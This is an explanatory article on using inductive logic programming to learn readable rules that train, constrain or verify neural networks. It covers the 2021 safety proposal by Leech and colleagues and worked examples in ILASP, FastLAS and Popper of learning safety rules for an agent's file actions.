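# Hybrid systems that use symbolic learners to generate specifications for neural networks: designs, benefits and limits

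## Rules learned from examples, and what a specification is

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples. A person can read these rules line by line. A neural network also learns from examples, but nobody can read its numerical weights as a statement of how it ought to behave. In some hybrid systems, an ILP system turns examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour into rules, which then shape a neural network's training, block some of its actions, or serve as the standard against which a verifier checks it. Leech, Schoots and Skalse proposed this arrangement as a safety measure in 2021. Much of the engineering was done for other reasons. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) reports that researchers put logical knowledge into networks to raise accuracy and to learn from less data,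 as well as to guarantee compliance.

### Predicates, clauses and logic programs

A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of given objects. A predicate together with its objects forms an atom: `father(a,b)` means that a is the father of b. A clause, or rule, joins atoms with an "if":

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". Capital letters are variables, which can stand for any object. So X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is the mother of Y. The part before `:-` is the head of the clause and the part after it is the body. A clause with no body and no variables is a fact. A logic program is a set of clauses from which a computer deduces consequences.

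Learning the grandparent relation is a common exercise in the field. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) sets it with a family of nine people, a to i. The learner receives background knowledge, which is whatever the user supplies before the learner sees any examples, and then some pairs that are grandparent and grandchild and some that are not:

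```
Background:  father(a,b)  father(a,c)  father(b,d)  father(b,e)
             mother(i,a)  mother(c,f)  mother(c,g)  mother(f,h)

Positive:    grandparent of (i,b) (i,c) (a,d) (a,e) (a,f) (a,g) (c,h)

Negative:    grandparent of (a,b) (b,c) (c,d) (d,e) (e,f) (f,g) (g,h) (h,i)
```

Nothing here defines "grandparent". *ANDRE* (2026), which presents a rule learner with neural components, reports a four-clause definition learned from a similar family, with one clause for each combination of mother and father. All four clauses are necessary for the nine-person family.

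| Body of the clause | Positive examples it accounts for |
|---|---|
| `mother(X,Z), mother(Z,Y)` | (c,h) |
| `father(X,Z), father(Z,Y)` | (a,d), (a,e) |
| `mother(X,Z), father(Z,Y)` | (i,b), (i,c) |
| `father(X,Z), mother(Z,Y)` | (a,f), (a,g) |

### The learning task

Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, define the most common form of the task. Given background knowledge $B$, positive examples $E^+$ and negative examples $E^-$, find a hypothesis $H$, itself a set of clauses, such that

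$$B \cup H \models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^+, \qquad B \cup H \not\models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^-.$$

The sign $\models$ means "entails", so $e$ is true in every situation where all of $B$ and $H$ are true. A hypothesis that meets the first condition is complete, and one that meets the second is consistent. The learner searches for $H$ in a hypothesis space, the set of all programs the user's restrictions permit. The clause `grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Y)` is neither complete nor consistent, since it entails none of the positive examples and does entail the negative example (a,b).

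Meeting both conditions does not make a hypothesis right. Suppose a learner adds two clauses to the four in the table:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), grandparent(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), grandparent(Z,Y).
```

The longer program makes i a grandparent of d, who is really i's great-grandchild. It is still complete and consistent, because none of the eight negative examples is a pair of that kind. Many systems would reject it for other reasons. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025), for example, defines the best hypothesis as the one that misclassifies the fewest examples and, among equals, has the fewest literals (atoms or negated atoms). That preference helps here, but it would do harm where the intended rule has an exception that no example shows, because the system would choose the shorter rule without the exception. In the family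 case, adding the negative example `grandparent(i,d)` would rule out the longer program regardless of its length.

Real examples also contain errors, so most systems relax the definition and look for a hypothesis that entails as many positive and as few negative examples as possible. Cropper and Dumančić give the default measure in Aleph, a widely used system, as positives entailed minus negatives entailed. A rule that entails 100 positives and one negative therefore scores 99 and beats a stricter rule that entails 90 positives and no negatives. The looser rule is better if the one negative was a labelling mistake, but if the label was correct, the rule permits behaviour that the user had marked as unacceptable.

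The main attraction of ILP is that it needs little data. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) reports that ILP can often generalise from a single example and that people can easily read the results. It also records the usual complaint that ILP has relied on background knowledge that domain experts write by hand, which takes effort. For example, someone who uses ILP to learn a rule for "grandparent" still has to supply `father` and `mother`.

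Many rules of conduct have exceptions, and plain clauses cannot express them. Logic programs therefore often include the word `not`:

```
allowed(A) :- requested(A), not deletes_file(A).
```

Here `not` means that the program cannot prove the atom. The program concludes that a requested action is allowed, but withdraws that conclusion if someone adds the fact that the action deletes a file. This is convenient but risky, because a missing fact counts as false. If a detector overlooks a deletion, the program can allow a forbidden action. Answer set programming (ASP) is a logic programming language that supports such exceptions, along with choices and constraints. A program made only of plain clauses has one intended model, or set of true atoms, while an ASP program can have one, several or none, called answer sets. A clause with an empty head is a constraint. For example, `:- executed(A), deletes_file(A),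 not approved(A)` removes every answer set in which an unapproved deletion takes place. Some newer ILP systems, such as ILASP, learn whole answer set programs.

### Requirements and descriptions

A formal specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a system is supposed to do. For a network $f$ that maps a list of input numbers to a list of output numbers, *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) treats a specification as a set of permitted inputs with their permitted outputs. Verification tools usually work with a precondition $P$ and a postcondition $Q$, and try to establish that

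$$\forall x:\ P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in neural network verification, shows a specification in its simplest form. The network receives five measurements of an aircraft's position and speed relative to an intruder and gives one of five pieces of advice. The engineers who designed the collision avoidance software wrote nine properties for it (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). Under the third, the advice must not be "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The verifier's input format expresses this property as intervals on the five measurements and a condition on the output.

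A specification describes what a system is supposed to do. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of course definitions drawn from a 1997 article by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, distinguishes indicative statements, which describe how the world is without the machine or in spite of it, from optative statements, which describe how people would like the world to be because of the machine. Requirements and specifications are optative.

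Much of the work on what are called specifications for neural networks is closer to describing what a network does than to stating what it should do. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that takes a trained network, a set of data and an output property such as "the prediction is class 3", and finds patterns of neuron activity associated with that output. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) presents similar descriptions as "formal specifications", and *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) also proposes using activation patterns as specifications. These descriptions are useful for understanding a network, and a verifier can check them. But if the network has learned to ignore cyclists, an accurate description will include that fault.

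Whether an ILP system's rules are a requirement or a description depends on where the labels came from. If people marked each example according to whether the action should have happened, the rules generalise their judgement. If the positive examples are logs of what a driver or program did, the rules describe that behaviour, and they become a requirement only when someone adopts them as one. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) openly uses the second kind of data. Its method mines specifications for networks in computer systems from the behaviour of reference algorithms, on the assumption that these algorithms are worth following.

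### Why few people write specifications for networks by hand

Developers tend to use neural networks for tasks they cannot specify. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) even counts the networks' ability to work without an explicit specification as a virtue. A formal definition of "there is a pedestrian in this image" would have to cover distance, orientation, occlusion, and the variety of human shapes and poses, and *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* calls writing one effectively impossible.

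One response is to specify the whole system rather than the network. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues do this for an automatic braking system. They require that whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance from every object exceeds some minimum. This requirement is easy to write in temporal logic, a notation for properties that must hold over time, but it does not yield a specification for the network that detects the objects. For that network, Seshia and colleagues could derive only guidance on where to search for failures.

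Part of the difficulty in writing a specification is finding terms to express it in. The ACAS Xu engineers could write their properties because each of the five inputs already had a meaning. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-dosing network, likewise writes its specification in terms of clinical quantities. Individual pixels have no such meaning. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that a first-order logic specification needs constants, predicates and functions, which raw sensor input does not supply. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gets round this by training a second network to recognise stop signs, so that a property of the driving network can refer to the second network's output. The quality of the specification then depends on how accurately the second network recognises stop signs.

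A designer must also decide which inputs a property should cover. Designers want guarantees for the inputs the network will receive in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues observe that in most cases nobody has a precise definition of that set. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example. Properties can also become very long in the standard format, VNN-LIB. For one image data set, a robustness property (small changes to the input must cause only small changes to the output) takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The format also lacked a formal semantics. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) addresses this, but ONNX, the model format it depends on, still has no formal semantics.

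Inductive logic programming (ILP) helps with only part of writing a specification. When the predicates already exist and people can recognise good and bad cases more easily than they can define them, learning the rule from cases spares people the hardest part of the writing. ILP does not link pixels to predicates, a step known as grounding.

### From the examples to the network

In the full pipeline, people first collect and label examples. A symbolic learner, normally an ILP system, combines them with background knowledge and returns rules. A domain expert reads the rules before they take effect, and can delete a clause or add a missing example and run the learner again. A reviewer of the six-clause grandparent program would have a fair chance of noticing the great-grandparents, but a much smaller chance if the program had several hundred clauses. The rules then go to the downstream network,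 which is the neural network, or the agent built on one, that they are meant to shape or check.

They can act on it in five places.

| Place | What the rule does there |
|---|---|
| Input features | The truth value of a rule becomes an extra input to the network. |
| Training loss | Outputs that break a rule raise the error that training tries to reduce. |
| Reward | An agent that learns by trial and error earns more for following the rules, or less for breaking them. |
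| Run-time check | A separate program tests each proposed action and can block it. |
| Verification target | A verifier tries to prove that the trained network obeys the rule, or finds a counterexample. |

A soft constraint penalises violations during training, whereas a hard constraint makes them impossible by construction. For example, a network trained with the rule that every shark is a fish might give an image a probability of 0.8 for "shark" and 0.6 for "fish". If the two labels are independent, the forbidden outcome, a shark that is not a fish, has probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which leaves 0.68 for the permitted ones. The semantic loss, a common soft constraint that *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) sets out in full, adds a penalty of −ln 0.68, or about 0.39, multiplied by a weight that the developer chooses. Training reduces the sum of this weighted penalty and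 the ordinary error, so the penalty may stay above zero. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) makes the same point about penalty methods in general.

To make the rule a hard constraint, the designer changes how the network produces its answer. One model in the survey by Giunchiglia and colleagues predicts only the most specific labels and infers the broader ones, so an item labelled "shark" is always labelled "fish" too, whatever the network's weights. Hard constraints on more complicated outputs can require a lot of computation. *Casper* (2026) reports that several methods scale to large problems by approximating the logic, and so lose the guarantee that the constraints hold. It presents a layer intended to scale while keeping that guarantee.

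Rules in the training loss or the reward act as soft constraints. A run-time check is a hard constraint as long as nothing bypasses it and the predicates have their correct values. Extra input features impose no constraint, since the network's output need not depend on them. Verification checks the network without changing it, and a proof covers only the property given to the verifier. That property may differ from the one used in training, even when both began as the same rule. Cordeiro and colleagues note that researchers have found mismatches between training and verification objectives even for simple robustness properties.

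## The 2021 proposal to use inductive logic programming as a specification module

Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2020) compared inductive logic programming (ILP) with deep learning on six properties that bear on safety, and ended by proposing that ILP generate specifications for other learning systems. They wrote the paper, *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, for the SafeAI workshop at the AI conference AAAI 2021. They surveyed existing work and did not build the system they proposed, so they supported the proposal with argument rather than results.

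The idea that safe agents should learn in logic is older than the 2021 proposal. A contribution to AAAI's 2002 symposium *Safe Learning Agents* defined such agents as ones whose learned behaviour people can predict and analyse. It called reinforcement learning a poor basis for them, because the behaviour emerges from trial and error, and recommended logic-based methods such as ILP instead. Leech and colleagues gave ILP a smaller role. They started from a framework by Ortega and Maini, under which a system is safe when people have specified its goals correctly, it acts on those goals robustly, and people have assurance of both. They expected ILP to help most with assurance, since a person can read the learned program and, up to a point, follow how the system arrived at it.

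### Six properties and their limits

An ILP user can impose a requirement by writing it into the background knowledge. Leech and colleagues call a learned program $M$ weakly consistent if it does not contradict the background knowledge $B$, and strongly consistent if there is still no contradiction once the positive examples $E^+$ are added:

$$B \wedge M \not\models \text{False}, \qquad B \wedge M \wedge E^+ \not\models \text{False}.$$

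Definitions of strong consistency vary. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *Formal Setting for ILP*, defines it with the negative examples instead of the positive ones.

Suppose $B$ contains the constraint `:- allowed(A), deletes_file(A)`, which means that no allowed action may delete a file. If $B$ also records a requested action that deletes a file, the rule `allowed(A) :- requested(A)` leads to a contradiction and the learner must reject it. If $B$ records no such action, the rule is weakly consistent, and the conflict appears only when somebody requests a deletion in actual use. The protection therefore depends on which cases the user included. Leech and colleagues add that examples expressing a requirement influence noise-tolerant systems but do not guarantee that the requirement is met, that probabilistic ILP can violate even weak consistency, and that an incomplete search can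 miss a program that exists.

The authors call a learner robust if a small change to the training data produces only a small change in the learned program. They compare two data sets by how much the sets of hypotheses that fit them overlap, and two programs by how often they agree on randomly drawn cases. ILP is usually robust to purely syntactic changes, such as renaming a predicate or repeating an example, but there are exceptions. Metagol, an ILP system, can return a different program if the examples are in a different order. Repeated examples may also change the result when a learner scores rules by counting. Under Aleph's default measure, the looser rule that beat a stricter one by 99 to 90 would score 89 and lose if the one negative example it covers appeared eleven times in the data and the system did not discard duplicates.

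Leech and colleagues point out that negating a single example can completely change ILP's output, so one mislabelled action could produce a different specification.

Every learner also needs a way to choose among the programs that fit its examples, known as its inductive bias. ILP users control much of this directly, by choosing which predicates may appear, how they may combine and how long a program may be. In deep learning, designers choose the architecture, but researchers understand much less about why training prefers one solution to another. But an ILP user who tightens the restrictions far enough has more or less written the answer by hand. Such tight restrictions take expert labour to write and may exclude the right rule.

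People can edit a logic program by adding or deleting clauses. If the program lacks a property, the smallest edit is to add that property as a clause, provided the result is still consistent. When rules have exceptions, such an edit can have wider effects than its author intended. For example, someone might add `deletes_file(A) :- overwrites_file(A)` to a program that forbids unapproved deletions, so that it also forbids unapproved overwrites. If the same program allows requested actions that do not delete a file, the new clause also removes that permission from every requested overwrite, approved or not.

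The sixth property is transparency. People choose most of the predicates in a learned program, so a reader can understand it piece by piece, although predicates that the learner invents may be harder to interpret. Leech and colleagues also cite a study with 16 participants in which an ILP program helped people apply a concept that they could not infer for themselves. Their description closely matches an experiment in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), but that experiment had 43 participants, and an earlier pilot had 16.

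Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a fictitious chemistry problem and gave 22 students examples without the rules. Thirteen tried to write the rules down, and one succeeded. The other 21 students averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a comprehension test, and 5.24 on a second test after seeing the rules that Metagol had learned. This is good evidence that short learned rules can help people, but all the students already knew Prolog, a logic programming language. In another experiment, only 32 of 78 students who had taken a Prolog course could name the relation defined by a four-clause recursive program for "ancestor". Wrong answers were typically too general, such as "related". A reviewer could misread a safety rule in the same way and approve it without understanding what it does.

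### Checking a learned program by resolution

Deciding whether a model satisfies a specification is NP-hard for both logic programs and neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Leech and colleagues nevertheless consider learned programs easy to check in practice, whereas they put the limit for complete network verifiers at thousands of nodes. Their claim covers any property written in Datalog, the part of logic programming without function symbols. Function symbols build new objects out of old ones, so without them a Datalog program deals only with a finite set of objects.

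To check a property $s$, the user adds its negation to the program $M$ and looks for a contradiction. If $M$ and $\neg s$ cannot both be true, $M$ entails $s$. The search uses resolution, a rule of inference that takes one clause containing an atom and another containing its negation, cancels the pair and joins what is left. Take this program:

```
forbidden(A) :- deletes_file(A), unapproved(A).
deletes_file(A) :- empties_folder(A).
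```

Let $s$ be the property that every unapproved action that empties a folder is forbidden. If $s$ is false, some action $k$ empties a folder, is unapproved and is not forbidden. So $\neg s$ adds the statements `empties_folder(k)`, `unapproved(k)` and the negation of `forbidden(k)`.

| Step | Result | How it follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | k is not forbidden | Part of $\neg s$ |
| 2 | k does not delete a file, or k is not unapproved | Step 1 and the first clause |
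| 3 | k does not delete a file | Step 2 and `unapproved(k)` |
| 4 | k does not empty a folder | Step 3 and the second clause |
| 5 | False | Step 4 and `empties_folder(k)` |

No such action can exist, so the program entails $s$. If the property were about overwriting a file, the search would end without a contradiction, because neither clause mentions overwriting. The action k would then be a counterexample, and a person could decide whether the program needs another clause.

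Many safety requirements are prohibitions, and for these the choice of predicate matters. A user can prove from plain clauses that an atom is true, but never that it is false. If the learned rules define `allowed`, resolution cannot prove that an action is not allowed, because the clauses are all satisfied when every action is allowed. Learning rules for `forbidden`, as in the example, avoids this problem.

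### Rules with exceptions

Plain Datalog has no `not`, but many ILP systems learn rules that use it. Cerna and Cropper's *Generalisation through Negation and Predicate Invention* presents a system that can learn Datalog programs with stratified negation, which means the computer can fully evaluate every predicate under a `not` before it uses the result. *FOLD-R++* (2021) describes another system, which learns rules with exceptions and also rules out loops through negation.

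These programs fall outside plain Datalog, and applying the check to them unchanged can give wrong answers. For example, the rule `allowed(A) :- requested(A), not deletes_file(A)` does not satisfy the property that every requested action is allowed. Negating this property introduces an action k that is requested but not allowed, without specifying whether k deletes a file. ILP systems commonly test their examples with SLDNF resolution, as Riguzzi notes in *Inductive Logic Programming*. This procedure treats whatever it cannot prove as false, so it would conclude that k does not delete a file and is therefore allowed. That contradicts the assumption that k is not allowed, so the procedure appears to have proved the property, even though the rule does not allow requested deletions. SLDNF works for a particular action when all the relevant facts are known, but k stands for any action.

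Reading `not` as ordinary logical negation prevents the false proof but weakens the rule. The rule then means only that a requested action is allowed or deletes a file, which is not enough to prove that any action is prohibited. It is better to read "if" as "if and only if", so that an action is allowed exactly when somebody requested it and it does not delete a file. Ordinary resolution can then prove that no file deletion is allowed.

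For this rule, the new reading also stays within the Bernays–Schönfinkel fragment, whose formulas have no function symbols and place every "there exists" before every "for all". Leech and colleagues extend their claim to this fragment, though the time required is then double-exponential. Some rules, such as the grandparent clauses, do not fit. There the parent Z appears only in the body, so the "only if" half requires that for every grandparent and grandchild there exists such a Z, which puts "for all" before "there exists".

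If a program has several answer sets, the user must also decide whether a property has to hold in all of them. In systems such as ILASP, a positive example needs to hold in only one, according to *Best-Effort Inductive Logic Programming via Fine-grained Cost-based Hypothesis Generation* (2017). A solver can still search for violations over a fixed, finite set of objects, but the result covers only those objects. Some learned rules with exceptions can therefore be checked, though the 2021 proposal's claim about Datalog is not enough to show this.

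### The proposed pipeline

Leech and colleagues propose ILP for cases where people cannot state a safety property directly but can give positive and negative examples of safe behaviour. They do not suggest that ILP should replace neural networks. People would read and edit the rules that ILP produces, verify them formally where the logic permits, and transfer them to another learning system that accepts logical expressions, such as a graph neural network.

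Suppose the examples are an approved file read and an approved deletion, both labelled safe, and an unapproved deletion labelled unsafe. Two rules fit:

```
forbidden(A) :- unapproved(A).
forbidden(A) :- unapproved(A), deletes_file(A).
```

A learner that prefers short programs will return the first rule, which also forbids every unapproved file read. If a reviewer finds that too strict, they can add an example of an unapproved read labelled safe, and the first rule will no longer fit the examples. The 2021 proposal calls the transfer to the other system lossless. This is true of the formula, but a network may still make little use of it.

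Requirements engineers had already designed a similar loop for conventional software. In *Learning Operational Requirements from Goal Models*, a model checker explores a system's possible behaviours to test a partial specification against a set of goals. If the test fails, an engineer turns the counterexample into positive and negative scenarios, and a learner uses these to improve the requirements. The goals are formal from the start, so the model checker can find missing cases by itself. The 2021 proposal may have no such goals, in which case whoever reads the rules has to find the missing cases. *AutoSpec* (2026) has since applied ILP to safety rules for language-model agents, using labelled records of the agents' actions as examples.

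### The authors' own doubts

Leech and colleagues doubt that many researchers will adopt ILP unless it performs competitively. Deep learning now dominates areas where ILP once succeeded, such as chemistry and protein-structure prediction. Part of the gap may exist because fewer people work on ILP. They count about 130 listed ILP researchers worldwide, compared with about 420 people at one deep learning laboratory. ILP's poor performance matters less in the proposed pipeline, because the network performs the task and ILP only has to learn the rules.

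A deeper problem is that the pipeline still needs symbolic data, so somebody has to describe each example in predicates. The authors also suspect that rules alone are not enough to capture most human concepts, which seem to depend on continuous features and on similarity to known examples.

Human values are especially hard to encode. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, captures some norms, but the authors think a complete encoding is unlikely because people's values conflict and depend on context. Learning from examples does not help if no rule in the permitted language fits them. When people disagree, their labels also contradict each other. A learner that must fit every example will then find no rule, and one that tolerates noise may learn only the majority's view.

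Their remaining doubt is that existing attempts to unify logic and neural networks tend to lose the safety properties that make ILP attractive. Their own proposal is also a hybrid, but it keeps the two parts separate. In a merged system, the learned knowledge may end up partly in numerical weights, which nobody can read or edit clause by clause. In the proposed pipeline, people inspect and correct an ordinary logic program before the network receives it, so the program keeps whatever safety properties it had. The network does not acquire those properties from the program. Its weights remain as hard to read as before, and even if the rules provably forbid unapproved deletions, the network may still make them.

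## How the symbolic learner turns examples into rules

The user of an ILP system limits the hypothesis space, and the system uses a score to choose among programs that fit the examples. The limits and the score both affect what the resulting specification requires, so a reviewer needs to see them as well as the examples.

### Language bias

Language bias is the set of restrictions a user places on the rules the learner may consider. Cropper and Dumančić point out that the space of programs is infinite without such restrictions, and call choosing suitable restrictions a major challenge.

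Each system has its own way of specifying which rules it may learn. Popper, which Cropper and Morel (2020) introduced in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, needs a list of the predicates allowed in the head of a rule and those allowed in the body. ILASP and FastLAS use mode declarations, which also specify each argument's type and whether it is a variable or a constant. Metagol uses templates for whole clauses, called metarules. The template `P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B)` covers all four clauses of the grandparent program.

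Cropper and Morel give a formula for the largest possible number of programs. Let $d_h$ and $d_b$ be the numbers of head and body predicates, $a$ the largest number of arguments any of them takes, $v$ the number of variables allowed in a clause and $m$ the number of atoms allowed in its body. There are then at most

$$C = d_h\, v^a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \binom{d_b\, v^a}{i}$$

clauses, and at most $\sum_{j=1}^{n} \binom{C}{j}$ programs of up to $n$ clauses. The term $v^a$ counts the ways of filling a predicate's arguments with variables. The grandparent task has one head predicate, two body predicates with two arguments each, three variables and two atoms per body, which gives $9 \times (18 + 153) = 1{,}539$ clauses. That is few enough to list, but they combine into about 233 billion programs of up to four clauses. Allowing a fourth variable raises the number of programs to about 212 trillion.

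### Four labelled file actions

Suppose someone wants a rule for when an agent's file actions are unsafe, and has labelled four of them.

| Example | Action | Label |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | Deletes a large file that is not temporary | Unsafe |
| e2 | Deletes a large system file | Unsafe |
| e3 | Deletes a small temporary file | Safe |
| e4 | Reads a large file that is not temporary | Safe |

In the input format that D'Asaro (2026) explains in *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial*, the task looks like this:

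```
#modeh(unsafe).
#modeb(deletes).    #modeb(system).
#modeb(small).      #modeb(temporary).
#modeb(not small).  #modeb(not temporary).

#pos(e1@10, {unsafe}, {}, {deletes.}).
#pos(e2@10, {unsafe}, {}, {deletes. system.}).
#pos(e3@10, {}, {unsafe}, {deletes. small. temporary.}).
#pos(e4@10, {}, {unsafe}, {reads.}).

#bias("penalty(1, head) :- in_head(X).").
#bias("penalty(1, body(X)) :- in_body(X).").
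```

The `#modeh` line defines what may appear in the head of a rule, and the `#modeb` lines define what may appear in the body. Each example has a name and a penalty, followed by the atoms that must hold, the atoms that must not hold, and the facts of the case. A file counts as large unless the facts include that it is small. The last two lines add a penalty of one point for each literal in a rule, so shorter rules are penalized less.

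Two rules with three literals fit all four examples:

```
unsafe :- deletes, not temporary.
unsafe :- deletes, not small.
```

The two rules give different results for deleting a small system file, which is unsafe only under the first rule, and for deleting a large temporary file, which triggers a warning only under the second.

### Popper: learning from failures

Popper generates a program and tests it on the examples. If the program fails, Popper adds constraints that rule out other programs that would also fail for the same reason, then generates another. The version that Cropper and Morel describe cannot learn rules containing `not`, so for the file task the user would have to supply two more predicates as background knowledge, such as `permanent` for files that are not temporary and `large` for files that are not small.

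Popper starts with the shortest programs. Some of its steps might be:

| Body of the rule | Unsafe examples entailed | Safe examples entailed | What Popper can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reads(A)` | None | e4 | One-rule programs that add conditions to it, and programs that contain it |
| `deletes(A)` | e1, e2 | e3 | Programs that contain it |
| `system(A)` | e2 | None | One-rule programs that add conditions to it |
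| `deletes(A), permanent(A)` | e1, e2 | None | The program fits, so the search ends |

Adding a condition to a rule cannot make it cover new cases. `system(A)` misses e1, so `system(A), deletes(A)` must miss it too, and Popper does not need to test the longer rule. Adding another rule to a program cannot remove cases it already covers, so no added rule can stop `deletes(A)` from covering e3. To show how this reduces testing, Cropper and Morel give an example in which three tests are enough to identify the right one of eight candidate programs for finding the last element of a list.

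Popper tries shorter programs before longer ones, so the first program that fits is one of the shortest. But `deletes(A), large(A)` is just as short, and Popper returns whichever of the two its solver happens to produce first.

In an added stage, later versions of Popper save every program that entails at least one positive example and no negative ones, such as the `system(A)` rule above, and then look for the smallest combination that entails all the positive examples. Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo (2025) describe this stage in *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming*. It helps when a specification needs several separate rules, because Popper can find them one at a time.

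### ILASP and FastLAS: length plus penalties

ILASP and FastLAS learn answer set programs, so they can use `not` directly. They can also leave an example uncovered, meaning that the learned program gets it wrong, if the user has given it a finite penalty. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, define the score of a program $H$ as

$$S(H) = |H| + \sum_{e\ \text{uncovered}} \text{pen}(e),$$

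where $|H|$ is the number of literals in the program and $\text{pen}(e)$ is the penalty of example $e$. The lowest score wins. An example with an infinite penalty must be covered.

ILASP first lists every rule the mode declarations permit. It then finds the best program it can and checks it against the examples. If the program fails to cover an example, ILASP works out which combinations of rules would cover it, adds this as a constraint and searches again. This guarantees a program with the lowest possible score, but the list of rules can become too long to handle. Law, Russo and Broda (2020) acknowledge in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* that none of the versions up to ILASP3 scales with the number of permitted rules.

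FastLAS works out a small set of candidate rules for each example and searches only those, rather than listing every permitted rule. The candidates are still enough to build at least one best program. In a small task about birds, D'Asaro found that ILASP listed ten permitted rules while FastLAS, given one example, kept a single candidate. In exchange, FastLAS cannot learn recursive rules, such as the usual definition of "ancestor", or rules that leave several outcomes open. According to *NeuralFastLAS* (2023), it also learns only predicates that the examples refer to directly. FastLAS 2.2.0, the version D'Asaro describes, includes a second, slower algorithm without this restriction.

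The scores for the file task show how much depends on the penalty.

| Learned program | Length | Examples it gets wrong | Score with penalty 10 | Score with penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `unsafe :- deletes, not temporary` | 3 | None | 3 | 3 |
| `unsafe :- deletes, not small` | 3 | None | 3 | 3 |
| `unsafe :- deletes` | 2 | e3 | 12 | 3 |
| `unsafe :- system` | 2 | e1 | 12 | 3 |
| No rules | 0 | e1, e2 | 20 | 2 |

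With a penalty of 10 per example, the two rules that fit every example tie for best. If the penalty drops to 1, the best program has no rules, because ignoring both unsafe actions adds two points to the score and the shortest accurate rule adds three. The specification then permits every action, even though the examples and the rules the learner can choose from haven't changed. A penalty of 2 would be enough to make the accurate rules best again.

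D'Asaro produced the same effect in FastLAS with two contradictory examples. FastLAS returned the rule when the example that required the rule had the higher penalty, and returned nothing when he swapped the penalties. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), which uses ILASP to learn automata that determine an agent's rewards, also gives an example in which finite penalties lead to a trivial solution.

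If the learner returns an empty program for `unsafe` or `forbidden`, the rules let every action through, and nobody may notice until something goes wrong. An empty program for `allowed` is less dangerous because it blocks every action, which somebody will notice at once. This is a disadvantage of learning prohibitions, which are otherwise easier to verify.

More data makes an empty result less likely, because penalties add up. With 50 unsafe deletions and a penalty of 1 each, ignoring them all would add 50 points to the score. But the learner may still miss rare exceptions. The condition `not temporary` makes the rule one point longer, so with a penalty of 1 it lowers the score only if at least two examples show a safe deletion of a temporary file.

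The learner may also ignore rare labels for the same reason. Law and colleagues warned in 2018 that when positive examples far outnumber negative ones, the learner is likely to treat all the negative ones as noise unless the user gives them a higher penalty. Records of an agent's work will usually contain many more safe actions than unsafe ones, so if the user leaves all penalties equal, the learner may ignore the unsafe actions that the specification is meant to rule out.

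### When several rules fit equally well

Examples rarely determine a single rule. In the file task, a person could choose between the two candidates by labelling one more case, the deletion of a small system file. If they label it unsafe, the `not small` rule no longer fits. If they also label the deletion of a large temporary file unsafe, the `not temporary` rule fails too. The shortest program that fits then has two rules, `unsafe :- system` and `unsafe :- deletes, not small`, with a total of five literals. This program also classifies reading a system file as unsafe, although no example covers that case. It is easy to find the most useful case to ask about when there are two short candidates to compare, but a learner normally returns only one program.

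The score can also determine which rule the learner chooses. D'Asaro gives FastLAS two access requests, one granted to a manager with high clearance and one denied to a staff member with low clearance. FastLAS returns a rule that grants access to managers. After he adds a line that gives any condition about roles a penalty of one extra point, it returns a rule that grants access to people with high clearance. A similar penalty on file size would make FastLAS choose the `not temporary` rule. This is a useful way to express a preference, but someone who reads only the learned rules will not know about it.

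Examples determine numerical limits especially loosely. In another of D'Asaro's tasks, the accepted cars have speeds of 60 and 80 and the rejected ones 30 and 110. FastLAS learns that speeds from 60 to 80 are acceptable. With whole-number limits, any lower limit from 31 to 60 and any upper limit from 80 to 109 would fit the examples just as well, so there are 900 possible ranges and the data do not show whether a speed of 90 is acceptable.

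Different systems can therefore return different specifications from the same data. In one small task in *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (2025), ILASP4 returned three facts, while a learner called ILSMmin returned two facts and a rule. Both programs solve the task. *Efficient Rule Induction by Ignoring Pointless Rules* (Cropper and Cerna, 2025) compared Popper with Reducer, a faster system built on Popper, on 449 tasks. Reducer was significantly more accurate on six tasks and less accurate on five. Both systems look for a program with the lowest training cost, but Cropper and Cerna explain that several programs can share that cost and still perform differently on new cases.

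### What can go wrong

The learner can only use the predicates it has. Suppose e1 and e2 were unsafe because their files had no backup, while the file in e3 had one. If nobody recorded backups, the learner will use size or temporary status as a substitute, and the resulting rule will fit all the examples. If nobody recorded size or temporary status either, e1 and e3 have identical descriptions and opposite labels, so no rule can fit both.

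A single missing fact can also change which rules fit the examples, because missing facts count as false. If the person who entered e3 forgot to note that the file was temporary, the `not temporary` rule would appear wrong about it. Only the `not small` rule would still fit, so a clerical error would have broken the tie between the two. When a neural network supplies the predicates, its mistakes enter the examples in the same way.

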